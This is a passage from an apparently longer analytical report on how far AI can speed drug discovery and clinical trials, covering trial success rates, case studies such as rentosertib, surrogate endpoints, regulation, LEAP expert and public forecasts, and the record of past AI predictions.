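The most quoted success rates for AI-discovered drugs come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by researchers at the Boston Consulting Group. They found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. The table repeats the calculation with each rate separately, then with both together, and adds a case in which the Phase II success rate doubles.

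| Assumption | Chance of approval | Drugs entering trials for each approval | Years from Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 7.9% | 13 | 10.5 |
| Phase I success rises to 85% | 12.9% | 8 | 10.5 |
| Phase II success rises to 40% | 10.9% | 9 | 10.5 |
| Both of these | 17.8% | 6 | 10.5 |
| Phase II success doubles to 58% | 15.7% | 6 | 10.5 |

If every drug passed Phase I and nothing else changed, the chance of approval would still be only 15%. It would be 27% if every drug passed Phase II instead. AI could therefore do the most good by improving results in Phase II, where drugs are most likely to fail.

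The last column stays the same because a successful drug goes through the same trials whether or not its rivals fail. Higher success rates can still bring forward the first treatment for a particular disease. Suppose companies start testing ten drugs for one disease at the same time. If each drug has a 7.9% chance of approval, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be approved. If each has a 17.8% chance, that rises to 86%, and patients are less likely to have to wait for a second round of drugs. This calculation overstates both chances because it treats the ten drugs as independent, when drugs for the same disease often act on the same target and fail together.

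### AI-discovered drugs in trials

The most careful count is Haque and Sai-Palm's *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), it found 117 drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and 8 had completed Phase II. Many of the others had not had time to complete Phase II, and a completed trial can have a disappointing result, so the 8 don't imply a success rate of 7%.

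The abstract's count is of "AI-enabled" drugs, a broad term that covers drugs whose developers used machine learning to choose a target, design a molecule or plan a trial. Another tracker counted more than 173 AI-designed drugs in early 2026. No regulator keeps an official list, so counts vary with the definition.

It is unclear whether AI has improved the odds of success in Phase II. Researchers at the Boston Consulting Group thought 40% was about the historical average. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* says the data company PitchBook reported the same 40% as an improvement on an average of 29%. But PitchBook noted that AI-focused companies had completed just ten trials. If four drugs out of ten succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, a range that includes both averages.

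Roland describes a fairer comparison, between AI-enabled drugs and other drugs from companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than for the other drugs, while Phase II success rates were about the same for both groups. The Phase II result is encouraging because if AI had only helped weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them should have failed in Phase II. A drug with a 75% chance of passing Phase I and average chances afterwards has an 11.4% chance of approval. However, the sample was again small, and industry-wide success rates did not change.

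One explanation for this pattern is that a drug can fail because the molecule is bad or because the theory of the disease is wrong. An article in ProMarket argues that AI has largely solved the first problem while "barely touching the second". A Phase I trial mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II also tests whether acting on the target helps patients. But "largely solved" is too strong, since the software company Schrödinger stopped developing a cancer drug in 2025 after two patients died from the treatment in Phase I. Roland also finds that most of the AI-enabled drugs in the comparison act on targets that scientists already knew, so they provide little evidence about whether AI can find new causes of disease.

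### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the best-documented case of AI finding both a drug's target and its molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, according to PharmaVoice.

Insilico's software picked out a protein called TNIK as a likely driver of the scarring, then generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company went from target to drug candidate in about 18 months, compared with a typical 4.5 years. Insilico then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

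*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the next trial, an early Phase II study of 71 patients in China, run mainly to check safety. The researchers randomly assigned patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting what. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each dose group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on the placebo.

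The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml in the 17 on the placebo (95% confidence interval −116.1 to 75.6).

These numbers are promising but weak. The gap between the groups is 118.7 ml, and a rough calculation from the two published intervals gives a 95% interval of about −11 to 248 ml. This just includes zero, so chance could explain the gap. The highest dose was also the best of three, and picking the best result after the fact tends to exaggerate an effect. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that only 12 of the 18 patients on that dose completed the treatment. Seven patients in the trial stopped because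 of liver problems, and four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life results as "largely inconclusive".

In a Phase II trial of Recursion's REC-994, a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on the placebo. This early sign of benefit did not last, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

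Insilico registered a Phase III trial of rentosertib in July 2026. The trial is expected to start at the end of August and treat about 320 patients for 52 weeks each. If recruitment took a year, the last patient would finish in the second half of 2028. AI saved about three years before the first human trial. Since then the drug has moved only somewhat faster than average, taking more than four years to go from Phase I to Phase III.

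### The drugs closest to approval

As of 18 November 2026, the FDA had not approved an AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The agency should decide on zasocitinib, Takeda's psoriasis drug, in early 2027. If the agency approves zasocitinib, some newspapers will probably call it the first AI drug, although LEAP's definition would most likely exclude it.

GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, is more clearly a product of recent AI. Generate:Biomedicines engineered it with AI and started the first of two Phase III trials in December 2025. The trials will include about 1,600 patients. In an earlier trial, half of a dose was still in the body after about 89 days, so patients might need few injections. GB-0895 blocks the same molecule as tezepelumab, an approved asthma drug, so it is more likely to work, but its success would mainly show that AI can improve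 on a known treatment.

Hassabis's company, Isomorphic Labs, is further behind. It raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but by the end of July it had not named a drug candidate or treated a patient. Hassabis once expected trials to begin by the end of 2025, and in January 2026 he moved that date to the end of 2026. In November he was still talking about moving the company's treatments towards trials. A delay of a year or two is little evidence of whether the drugs will work. But his forecast for his own company's first trial slipped by a year, so his dates for the end of all disease need a very wide margin of error.

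The first AI-designed drug to enter human trials also reached them quickly. In January 2020 Exscientia and its Japanese partner began testing DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after less than a year of research to find the molecule. They had abandoned it by early 2022 because it did not meet their Phase I criteria.

### Whether very good drugs get through trials faster

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. If a cancer drug adds two months of life, researchers need a huge study to tell that benefit from chance, and regulators must weigh it against the side effects. A drug with a large effect would need less testing. Amodei's example is the mRNA Covid vaccines, which regulators cleared in nine months. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he speculated that trials might take one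 year once AI designs better drugs.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher who campaigns for more efficient trials, replies that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. Teslo points out that however good the drug is, a company still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and ship medicines to hospitals. It also takes time for patients to respond to the drug and for any side effects to appear.

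Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can imitate the disease well by removing a rat's ovaries, and a drug that strengthens the rat's bones usually works in people. Partly for this reason, 83.7% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Osteoporosis trials are still slow despite these good predictions. The trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage trials.

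The trials are so large because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them. For a trial that compares two equal groups, a standard approximation is

events needed ≈ 42 / (ln *r*)²

where *r* is the rate of fractures on the new drug divided by the rate on the existing treatment. The 42 gives researchers a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms. Suppose that 2% of patients on the existing treatment break a bone each year, and that the trial has 12,000 patients.

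| Reduction in fractures | *r* | Fractures needed | Time to reach that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 510 | 2.4 years |
| 50% | 0.50 | 90 | 6 months |
| 75% | 0.25 | 22 | 2 months |

Osteoporosis drugs are reliable, but each new one improves only modestly on the last. A company with a drug that prevented 75% of the remaining fractures could run a trial a tenth as large and have an answer in about 18 months. So Teslo's example refutes the claim that *reliable* drugs get through trials quickly, but not Amodei's original argument, which was about *powerful* drugs.

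Even a very powerful drug would face other limits. In a trial of 1,200 people, only 600 take the new drug. Even if none of them has a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect up to one patient in 200, which matters a great deal for a drug that millions of healthy-looking people would take for decades. A short trial also can't show whether the benefit lasts. Teslo notes that researchers can stop a trial early if the drug is doing overwhelmingly well, but she doesn't regard this as a general solution.

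The Covid vaccines had several advantages besides a large effect. The virus was spreading so fast that Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people recorded 170 cases within months, all but 8 of them in the placebo group. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, and companies overlapped trial phases they normally run in sequence. The FDA granted the first vaccine emergency authorisation in December 2020 but did not fully approve it until August 2021.

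A one-year trial is therefore plausible for a fast-spreading infection or a cancer that shrinks within weeks. It is much less plausible for Alzheimer's prevention or ageing, both of which are on Amodei's list of predicted cures, because a drug may need years to have a measurable effect.

Teslo also argues that slow trials will make AI less useful. Most AI systems for drug development learn from data on animals and cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict human results with near certainty, they would need much more data from small, early human trials, which also take time. The pace of these trials therefore limits how soon AI can reach the very high success rates that Amodei expects.

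### Surrogate endpoints

An endpoint is the outcome a trial measures. A clinical endpoint is something patients care about directly, such as a fracture, a stroke or death. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for a clinical one, such as bone density for fractures or tumour size for survival. Because surrogates change sooner, they can shorten a trial by years. Drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA often grants based on a surrogate, complete their trials about three years faster, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*.

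Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that about 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogates, compared with about half for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI produces good drugs for every disease but trials stay as they are, companies will probably concentrate on diseases with quick endpoints and leave ageing until last.

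A drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient. In 1990 Riggs and colleagues reported on a four-year trial of fluoride in women with osteoporosis. Fluoride raised the bone density of the spine, the surrogate, by 35%, but the new bone was weak. The treatment did not significantly reduce spinal fractures, and the women who took it had more fractures elsewhere than those who did not.

Researchers therefore have to show, across many past trials, that a surrogate predicts the real outcome. The effort to get the FDA to accept bone density as a surrogate took 12 years. Teslo blames the delay on data scattered among companies, a shortage of funding for work that would benefit every competitor, and a slow and unclear approval process. AI could search for promising surrogates and analyse old trials. But a new kind of drug, such as one that slows ageing, has no old trials with long follow-up,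 so somebody has to run long trials first.

### Changing how regulators handle trials

In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved their science and safety. The company then only notifies the national regulator, which can inspect the trial or stop it. In the United States, a company normally needs review by both an ethics board and the FDA. Teslo would let US companies run most Phase I trials of ordinary drugs on the Australian model, and keep the FDA's prior review for riskier ones such as new gene therapies. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites start treating patients about twice as fast. The change would save months early in a process that takes over ten years, so its main benefit may be that researchers learn sooner from small human trials.

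The FDA has started to adapt in other ways. It has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications, and in December 2025 it accepted an AI tool for assessing liver disease in trials. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that would cut its review of selected drugs to one or two months. The typical review takes less than ten months, so a voucher could save at most about nine.

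AI could save more time by helping to run the trials, for example by finding eligible patients and choosing hospitals that recruit well. OpenAI, which sells AI to drug companies, cites an estimate that such tools could shorten trials by more than 20%. A 20% cut to the 9.2 years of Phases I to III would save about 1.8 years, but most of the wait would remain. So far, development times across the industry have grown longer.

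### A use of AI that needs no new drug

AI can help patients sooner where it improves something that hospitals already do. In Sweden, Gommers and colleagues tested AI in breast cancer screening in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, and published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other, AI scored the scans for risk, and one radiologist read most of them while two read the riskiest.

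Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44%, a reduction that could alone justify using it where radiologists are scarce.

The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. The scan either missed these cancers or they grew quickly afterwards, and they tend to be more dangerous. Counting them matters because the detection rate can rise without benefiting any woman if the extra cancers are slow ones that would never have caused trouble. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that AI can safely take over some of the scan reading, but it doesn't yet show that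 fewer women will die.

The trial began in 2021, so evaluating even this software took nearly five years. But it works on scans that clinics already take, and a health service satisfied with the evidence can introduce it within months. AI's early medical benefits seem more likely to come from uses like this than from new drugs.

### Dates for a drug designed in 2027

If AI designs a promising molecule in mid-2027 and the drug succeeds, its approval date will depend mostly on the disease.

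The earliest date assumes a cancer drug that works so well that tumours visibly shrink. A precedent is adagrasib, a lung cancer drug that took 2.9 years from its first human trial to its application for approval, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*. That study covered only drugs for rare diseases, and their median was 7.2 years. The middle date uses the industry averages. The late date is for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's. It assumes the company has to repeat Phase II to find the right dose, and Phase III takes two years to recruit patients and five to follow them.

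| Step | Earliest | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal safety tests | 0.5 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phases I to III | 2.9 years | 9.2 years | 16.5 years |
| Application and review | 0.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| **Approval** | **Summer 2031** | **Start of 2039** | **Spring 2046** |

If AI shortened the trials by 20%, the middle date would move to early 2037 and the late one to the end of 2042. A vaccine in a new pandemic could arrive years before the earliest date. None of these dates includes the time a drug takes to reach patients after approval. For hepatitis C, that delay has left most patients without proper treatment.

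All three dates also assume that the drug is approved. A drug that enters trials in 2028 has a 7.9% chance of approval at the industry's average success rates, and about an 18% chance at the best rates reported so far for AI-discovered drugs.

A drug developed at average speed will win approval by the end of 2035 only if its first human trial began by the middle of 2025. So if AI is to end most disease within a decade, it will have to do so mainly with drugs that are already in trials, or with new ones that get through trials several times faster than average.

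## What experts, forecasters and the public expect for science and medicine

Most forecasters expect clinical trials to delay AI-discovered drugs for years. LEAP has quantified this expectation, and two of its surveys deal mainly with science or health. LEAP's second survey, in August and September 2025, collected answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the US public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the tenth survey, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026.

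| Question | Asked | Median forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs, 2027 | Aug–Sept 2025 | Experts 1.6%, public 2.5% |
| The same share, 2030 | Aug–Sept 2025 | Experts 5% |
| The same share, 2040 | Aug–Sept 2025 | Experts 25%, superforecasters 45%, public 15% |
| Share of physics papers that use AI, 2030 | Aug–Sept 2025 | Experts 25%, public 20% |
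| Share of materials science papers that use AI, 2030 | Aug–Sept 2025 | Experts 30%, public 20% |
| Share of medical papers that use AI, 2030 | Aug–Sept 2025 | Experts 30%, public 24% |
| World deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, if AI progress is slow | June–July 2026 | Experts 1.65 million |
| The same deaths, if AI progress is rapid | June–July 2026 | Experts 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100, if AI progress is slow | June–July 2026 | Experts 85 years |
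| US life expectancy in 2100, if AI progress is rapid | June–July 2026 | Experts 95 years |

The last four forecasts are conditional. Panelists made separate forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress by 2030.

### What AI-discovered drugs will earn

The experts disagreed widely about 2040. A quarter of them put the share of sales at 10% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. Individual experts were also very unsure. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a share below 10% and a 25% chance of one above 43%. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from 15% to 70%, and the middle half of the public's ran from about 7% to 30%.

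Panelists with low forecasts wrote mostly about time. One pointed out that drugs take more than ten years to get through trials and approval, and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have reached Phase III yet. Others argued that early AI drugs had done well in Phase I but no better than average in Phase II. Roland's later comparison of AI-enabled drugs with other drugs supports this claim.

Panelists with high forecasts expected AI to speed up the cycle of designing, making and testing molecules. Some hoped it would simulate a drug's effects on the body well enough to simplify trials. Many argued that every company would be using AI by 2040, because those that did not would fall behind. Sceptics replied that drug companies are slow to take up new methods and could need at least a decade. Some panelists expected the Trump administration to shorten drug approval, while others thought disruption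 at the FDA would delay it.

The 2040 forecast depends more on the next year or two than it seems to. At average speed, a drug approved in mid-2039 must enter human trials around the start of 2029, and its developers must choose the molecule about a year earlier. Unless trials get much faster, most of the drugs that LEAP counts in 2040 will therefore be molecules that companies choose by about the start of 2028. The forecast depends largely on how many of those companies are already using recent AI. It doesn't require general AI, and it could come true without any disease becoming curable.

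The forecasts for 2027 already look too high. The FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug by mid-November 2026. Even rentosertib would probably not count if approved, because it had entered human trials by mid-2022, before AI had the abilities that LEAP's definition requires. Unless the institute's staff interpret the definition loosely, the share for 2027 will probably be zero or close to it.

Superforecasters are usually more cautious than LEAP's experts. They expected self-driving cars to provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the experts expected 20%. Murphy and colleagues found that drug discovery was the only subject on which superforecasters expected more from AI than the experts did, and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. Superforecasters spent about twice as long on each survey and may have read the rules more closely, which could explain the gap. If they answered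 45% because those rules could count almost every new drug once AI is routine, they may be no more hopeful than the experts about what the drugs will do for patients.

### How many papers will use AI

LEAP's question about research papers builds on an earlier study, which judged from abstracts whether papers in physics, materials science and medicine were "AI-engaged". In 2022 about 3% of them were. The experts expect this share to grow roughly tenfold by 2030, which LEAP describes as about five times the average pace from 1985 to 2022.

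That average includes decades in which the share barely moved. Some panelists noted that the share had roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022. If it triples twice more in the eight years to 2030, it will rise from 3% to 27%, which is almost exactly what the experts forecast. So they expect AI to keep spreading through science at the pace it had before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

This seems cautious, which may be partly due to how the study counts papers. Several panelists thought scientists would stop mentioning AI in abstracts, just as they no longer mention using a computer. Others replied that big publishers increasingly require authors to disclose AI use, though the details often appear only in the body of the paper.

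In medicine, forecasters who gave high estimates pointed to AI's use in reading scans and to the huge amount of data in patients' electronic records. Those who gave low estimates expected privacy rules and ethical concerns to slow AI's spread. They also noted that many medical papers only describe a group of patients and what happened to them, and that ordinary statistics are more reliable for this work. In physics, panelists expected AI to spread faster in data-rich fields such as astronomy than in theoretical work.

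A higher share would not necessarily mean more discoveries, because a paper that used AI to tidy a chart could count the same as one in which AI found the cause of a disease.

### Deaths from three infectious diseases

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The experts' median forecast was that deaths in 2050 would be 34% lower than in 2023 if AI progress is slow (a fall of about 1.5% a year) and 80% lower if it is rapid (about 5.8% a year). Superforecasters and the public expected a smaller difference between the two cases.

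Many panelists doubted that new treatments discovered by AI would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term. They blamed the deaths on poverty and poor health systems. Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis with antibiotics, control HIV with daily pills and cure most malaria within days. Many of the people who die never get a diagnosis, or cannot reach or afford a clinic, so a better drug alone would not help them.

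This argument is strong, but it overlooks that a discovery can also make delivery easier. Tuberculosis patients usually have to take pills for months while a health worker checks that they keep taking them. A weak health system could much more easily deliver a cheap vaccine that gave lifelong protection. If AI helped to find one, deaths could fall quickly even in countries that stayed poor.

Some panelists thought AI would reduce deaths indirectly, by making poor countries richer. But overall, the panel expects growth to rise more in rich countries. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and developing economies to grow by about 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. The increase for developing economies is still meaningful, since an economy doubles in 12 years at 6% and in 16 at 4.4%.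 Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poor countries of their usual way of moving workers into better jobs.

Amodei is much more hopeful on both counts. He thinks powerful AI could make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infections within about a decade of its arrival. Murphy and colleagues quote his "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in the developing world, which he described as perhaps a goal to aim for. The experts gave only a 10% chance that growth there would reach 11% in 2050. Their forecast of 500,000 deaths means that three diseases doctors can already treat would still be killing more than 1,300 people a day twenty years after rapid progress.

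### How long Americans will live

LEAP's forecast for 2100 uses *period* life expectancy, the average age that newborns would reach if death rates at every age stayed as they were in that year. The US figure is now 79. It rose by about 13 years in the 77 years from 1946 to 2023, and the same pace over the next 77 years would bring it to 92 in 2100.

The experts forecast 85 years if AI progresses slowly, which is well below that trend, and only three years above the trend if AI progresses rapidly. One reason to expect slower gains is that few American children now die, so most of the remaining gains have to come from keeping older people alive, which is harder.

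Amodei predicts a lifespan of about 150, almost double today's. Experts forecast an increase of about a fifth if progress is rapid. Life expectancy would be 150 if people of every age had a one-in-150 chance of dying each year. Americans in their mid-fifties face roughly that risk now, so medicine would have to stop the risk from rising after that age.

Amodei's prediction describes what treatment might make possible, while LEAP's figure is an average that includes people who die in car crashes, die of overdoses or cannot pay for treatment. Many panelists thought richer Americans would get most of the benefit. Others expected AI to tackle the main causes of death in ways everyone could afford, or pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer than Americans.

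Even so, most of the gap remains. LEAP's rapid scenario assumes very capable AI by 2030, which leaves 70 years to find treatments, test them and get them to patients. People who forecast a life expectancy of 95 under that assumption doubt that AI can do nearly as much about ageing as Amodei expects, or that Americans will ever get the full benefit, so their disagreement with him isn't only about timing. Neither side has much evidence about ageing itself.

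Amodei also expects cures for most mental illness. LEAP's survey of benefits did not cover that, but it did cover life satisfaction, which people around the world rate from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the panel's medians for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, however fast AI progressed. Both forecasts could be right, because curing depression would transform many lives but might raise the world average only slightly. Still, the panel's answers don't suggest that it expects people to feel much better.

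### What the public thinks of AI in medicine

Opinion polls mostly measure what people want or feel comfortable with, so their results are not forecasts. They matter because doctors and hospitals will find it harder to use AI if patients object.

The most recent survey is from the Pew Research Center, which questioned 3,488 US adults in June. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) published the results on 29 October in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. In the survey, 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Americans were split on whether AI would improve patients' health, and young adults had become more pessimistic about this since 2022. About three in ten thought AI could make care easier to get. Pasquini (2026) adds that 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, while 10% expected AI to improve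 it.

People were more open to AI when a human checked its work. Of the jobs Pew asked about, Americans were most willing to let AI translate for patients and least willing to let it decide insurance claims.

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports from the same survey that 46% of Americans were not sure whether a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, while 16% said one had and 37% said none had. Of the 16%, only about a fifth said they understood very well how AI had been used. In the survey, 81% thought a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans, and 56% wanted to be told even if it only schedules their appointments.

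Other polls from 2026 show that people can be hopeful about science and still distrust AI. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans were optimistic about scientific advances but worried about jobs, and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) reported that more adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one. Guskin and Schreier (2026), in *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, gave the figures as 40% and 16% over the next 20 years.

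People are also using AI more while becoming warier of it in medicine. Guskin and Schreier note that 49% of adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the wording of that question in 2026. In a January survey for a medical centre at Ohio State University, the polling company SSRS found that 42% were open to AI in their own health care, down from 52% in 2024.

In a statement from August, reposted by the software developer Willison (2026), Amodei blames the public's hostility on decades of distrust in companies, governments and the technology industry, and writes that people see AI as one more way to cheat them. He admits that the promise to cure cancer is now "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people find it deceptive. He thinks actually curing cancer would help, but an advertising campaign would not.

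He gives no figures for how many people feel deceived. The CBS poll suggests many Americans expect AI to advance science. Their doubts may be more about whether companies will share the benefits, which would fit his explanation.

### Why the groups disagree

The public and the experts disagree partly because they know different things. The public expected more than the experts did from AI-discovered drugs in 2027 and less in 2040. People who don't know how long trials take will tend to guess too high for next year, and people who haven't followed AI closely may guess too low for 15 years from now. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because when Murphy and colleagues split 832 members of the public by the accuracy of their earlier forecasts, neither half consistently expected faster progress from AI.

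LEAP's experts have gaps in their knowledge too, since the panel has no group of biologists or physicians. The heads of biotechnology companies who spoke to Transformer, such as Jacob Kimmel of NewLimit, worry most about data that nobody can collect quickly. That problem would remain even if AI improved as fast as Amodei expects, which is a reason to take the panel's low forecasts seriously, especially for diseases of old age.

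Large drug companies are investing in AI, which suggests that they expect it to be useful. According to Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix*, Eli Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia are building a $1 billion drug discovery laboratory. Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson all work with Isomorphic Labs. But a company can make money from AI that finds somewhat better molecules somewhat sooner, so these investments don't imply that the companies expect anything close to a tenfold speed-up.

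AI companies have stronger reasons to promise cures. Axios cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic talked about moving further into health care to reassure investors before selling shares to the public. Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers of health technology companies, calls the industry's interest in medicine "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". Amodei wrote that he hoped for "incredible results in the coming years" and "early glimmers in the coming months", but he didn't say what would count as either, so nobody could check whether these hopes were met.

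Working in the AI industry does not seem to be enough to make people optimistic. Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy experts on many questions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences, and LEAP has few people from the top laboratories. But industry employees, who have money and careers at stake, gave much the same answers as economists. The unusual optimism of company leaders may therefore have more to do with their particular position. They see new models early and need to raise money, and many founded their companies because they already believed in the technology.

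The largest differences probably come from different assumptions about the AI itself. Amodei pictured millions of virtual biologists. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, so most of them were presumably not picturing this when they forecast drug sales in 2040. The experts' forecasts for science also predate the rise in expectations that the Forecasting Research Institute found in spring 2026, so those forecasts might well be higher now.

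The conditional forecasts from June and July 2026 are more useful here because they specify what kind of AI to assume. A reader who thinks rapid progress by 2030 is likely can start from the forecasts of 500,000 deaths and 95 years, even if the typical LEAP expert thinks such progress unlikely. To accept Amodei's predictions, the reader would also need reasons to think that AI can stop ageing and that new treatments will reach poor countries within a few years.

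## How past forecasts have turned out

Earlier forecasts about AI help show how far to trust the present ones. Some were about ability, or what an AI system would be able to do, such as prove a theorem or read a scan. Others were about impact, or what would change in the world as a result, such as how many radiologists hospitals employ. Over the past two years most forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, while several well-known promises about medicine have failed. But some forecasts have overestimated AI's abilities or underestimated its impact.

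### Early predictions of machine intelligence

In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than predicted. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, though people may disagree about its importance. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

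In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like everyone else's, and recent predictions closely resembled older ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that people expect AI to arrive just before they would die.

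A predicted date about twenty years away is soon enough to interest people and late enough that nobody will check it for a while. The collection of past forecasts may exaggerate how optimistic people were, since someone who expects human-level AI in 300 years has little reason to write about it. Still, for roughly half a century the best-known forecasts of AI's abilities were far too early, which may have made later researchers cautious.

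### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. In late summer that year, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve it. The experts' median forecasts were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely about 2030. A quarter of them gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

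In the reasons LEAP published, people with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. They thought success in school mathematics competitions meant little, because contestants spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Several thought a solution would need deep new concepts, which language models could not produce without an entirely new design. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems.

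Forecasters with high estimates often cited Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point.

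On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found such a flow. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents worked for 88 hours, sent each other almost 5 million messages and used several million dollars' worth of computing. Another AI model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hassabis's forecast was about two months too early, and the solution came from a rival company.

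On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians verified the next day with several checking programs.

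The low forecasters were wrong that AI would need an entirely new design, since Claude is a language model. Their doubts about originality were a little more justified for Navier–Stokes, because two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that blows up. Their method needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize problem does not allow, and the agents found a way to use a smooth one. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

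### How the prize rules affect the score

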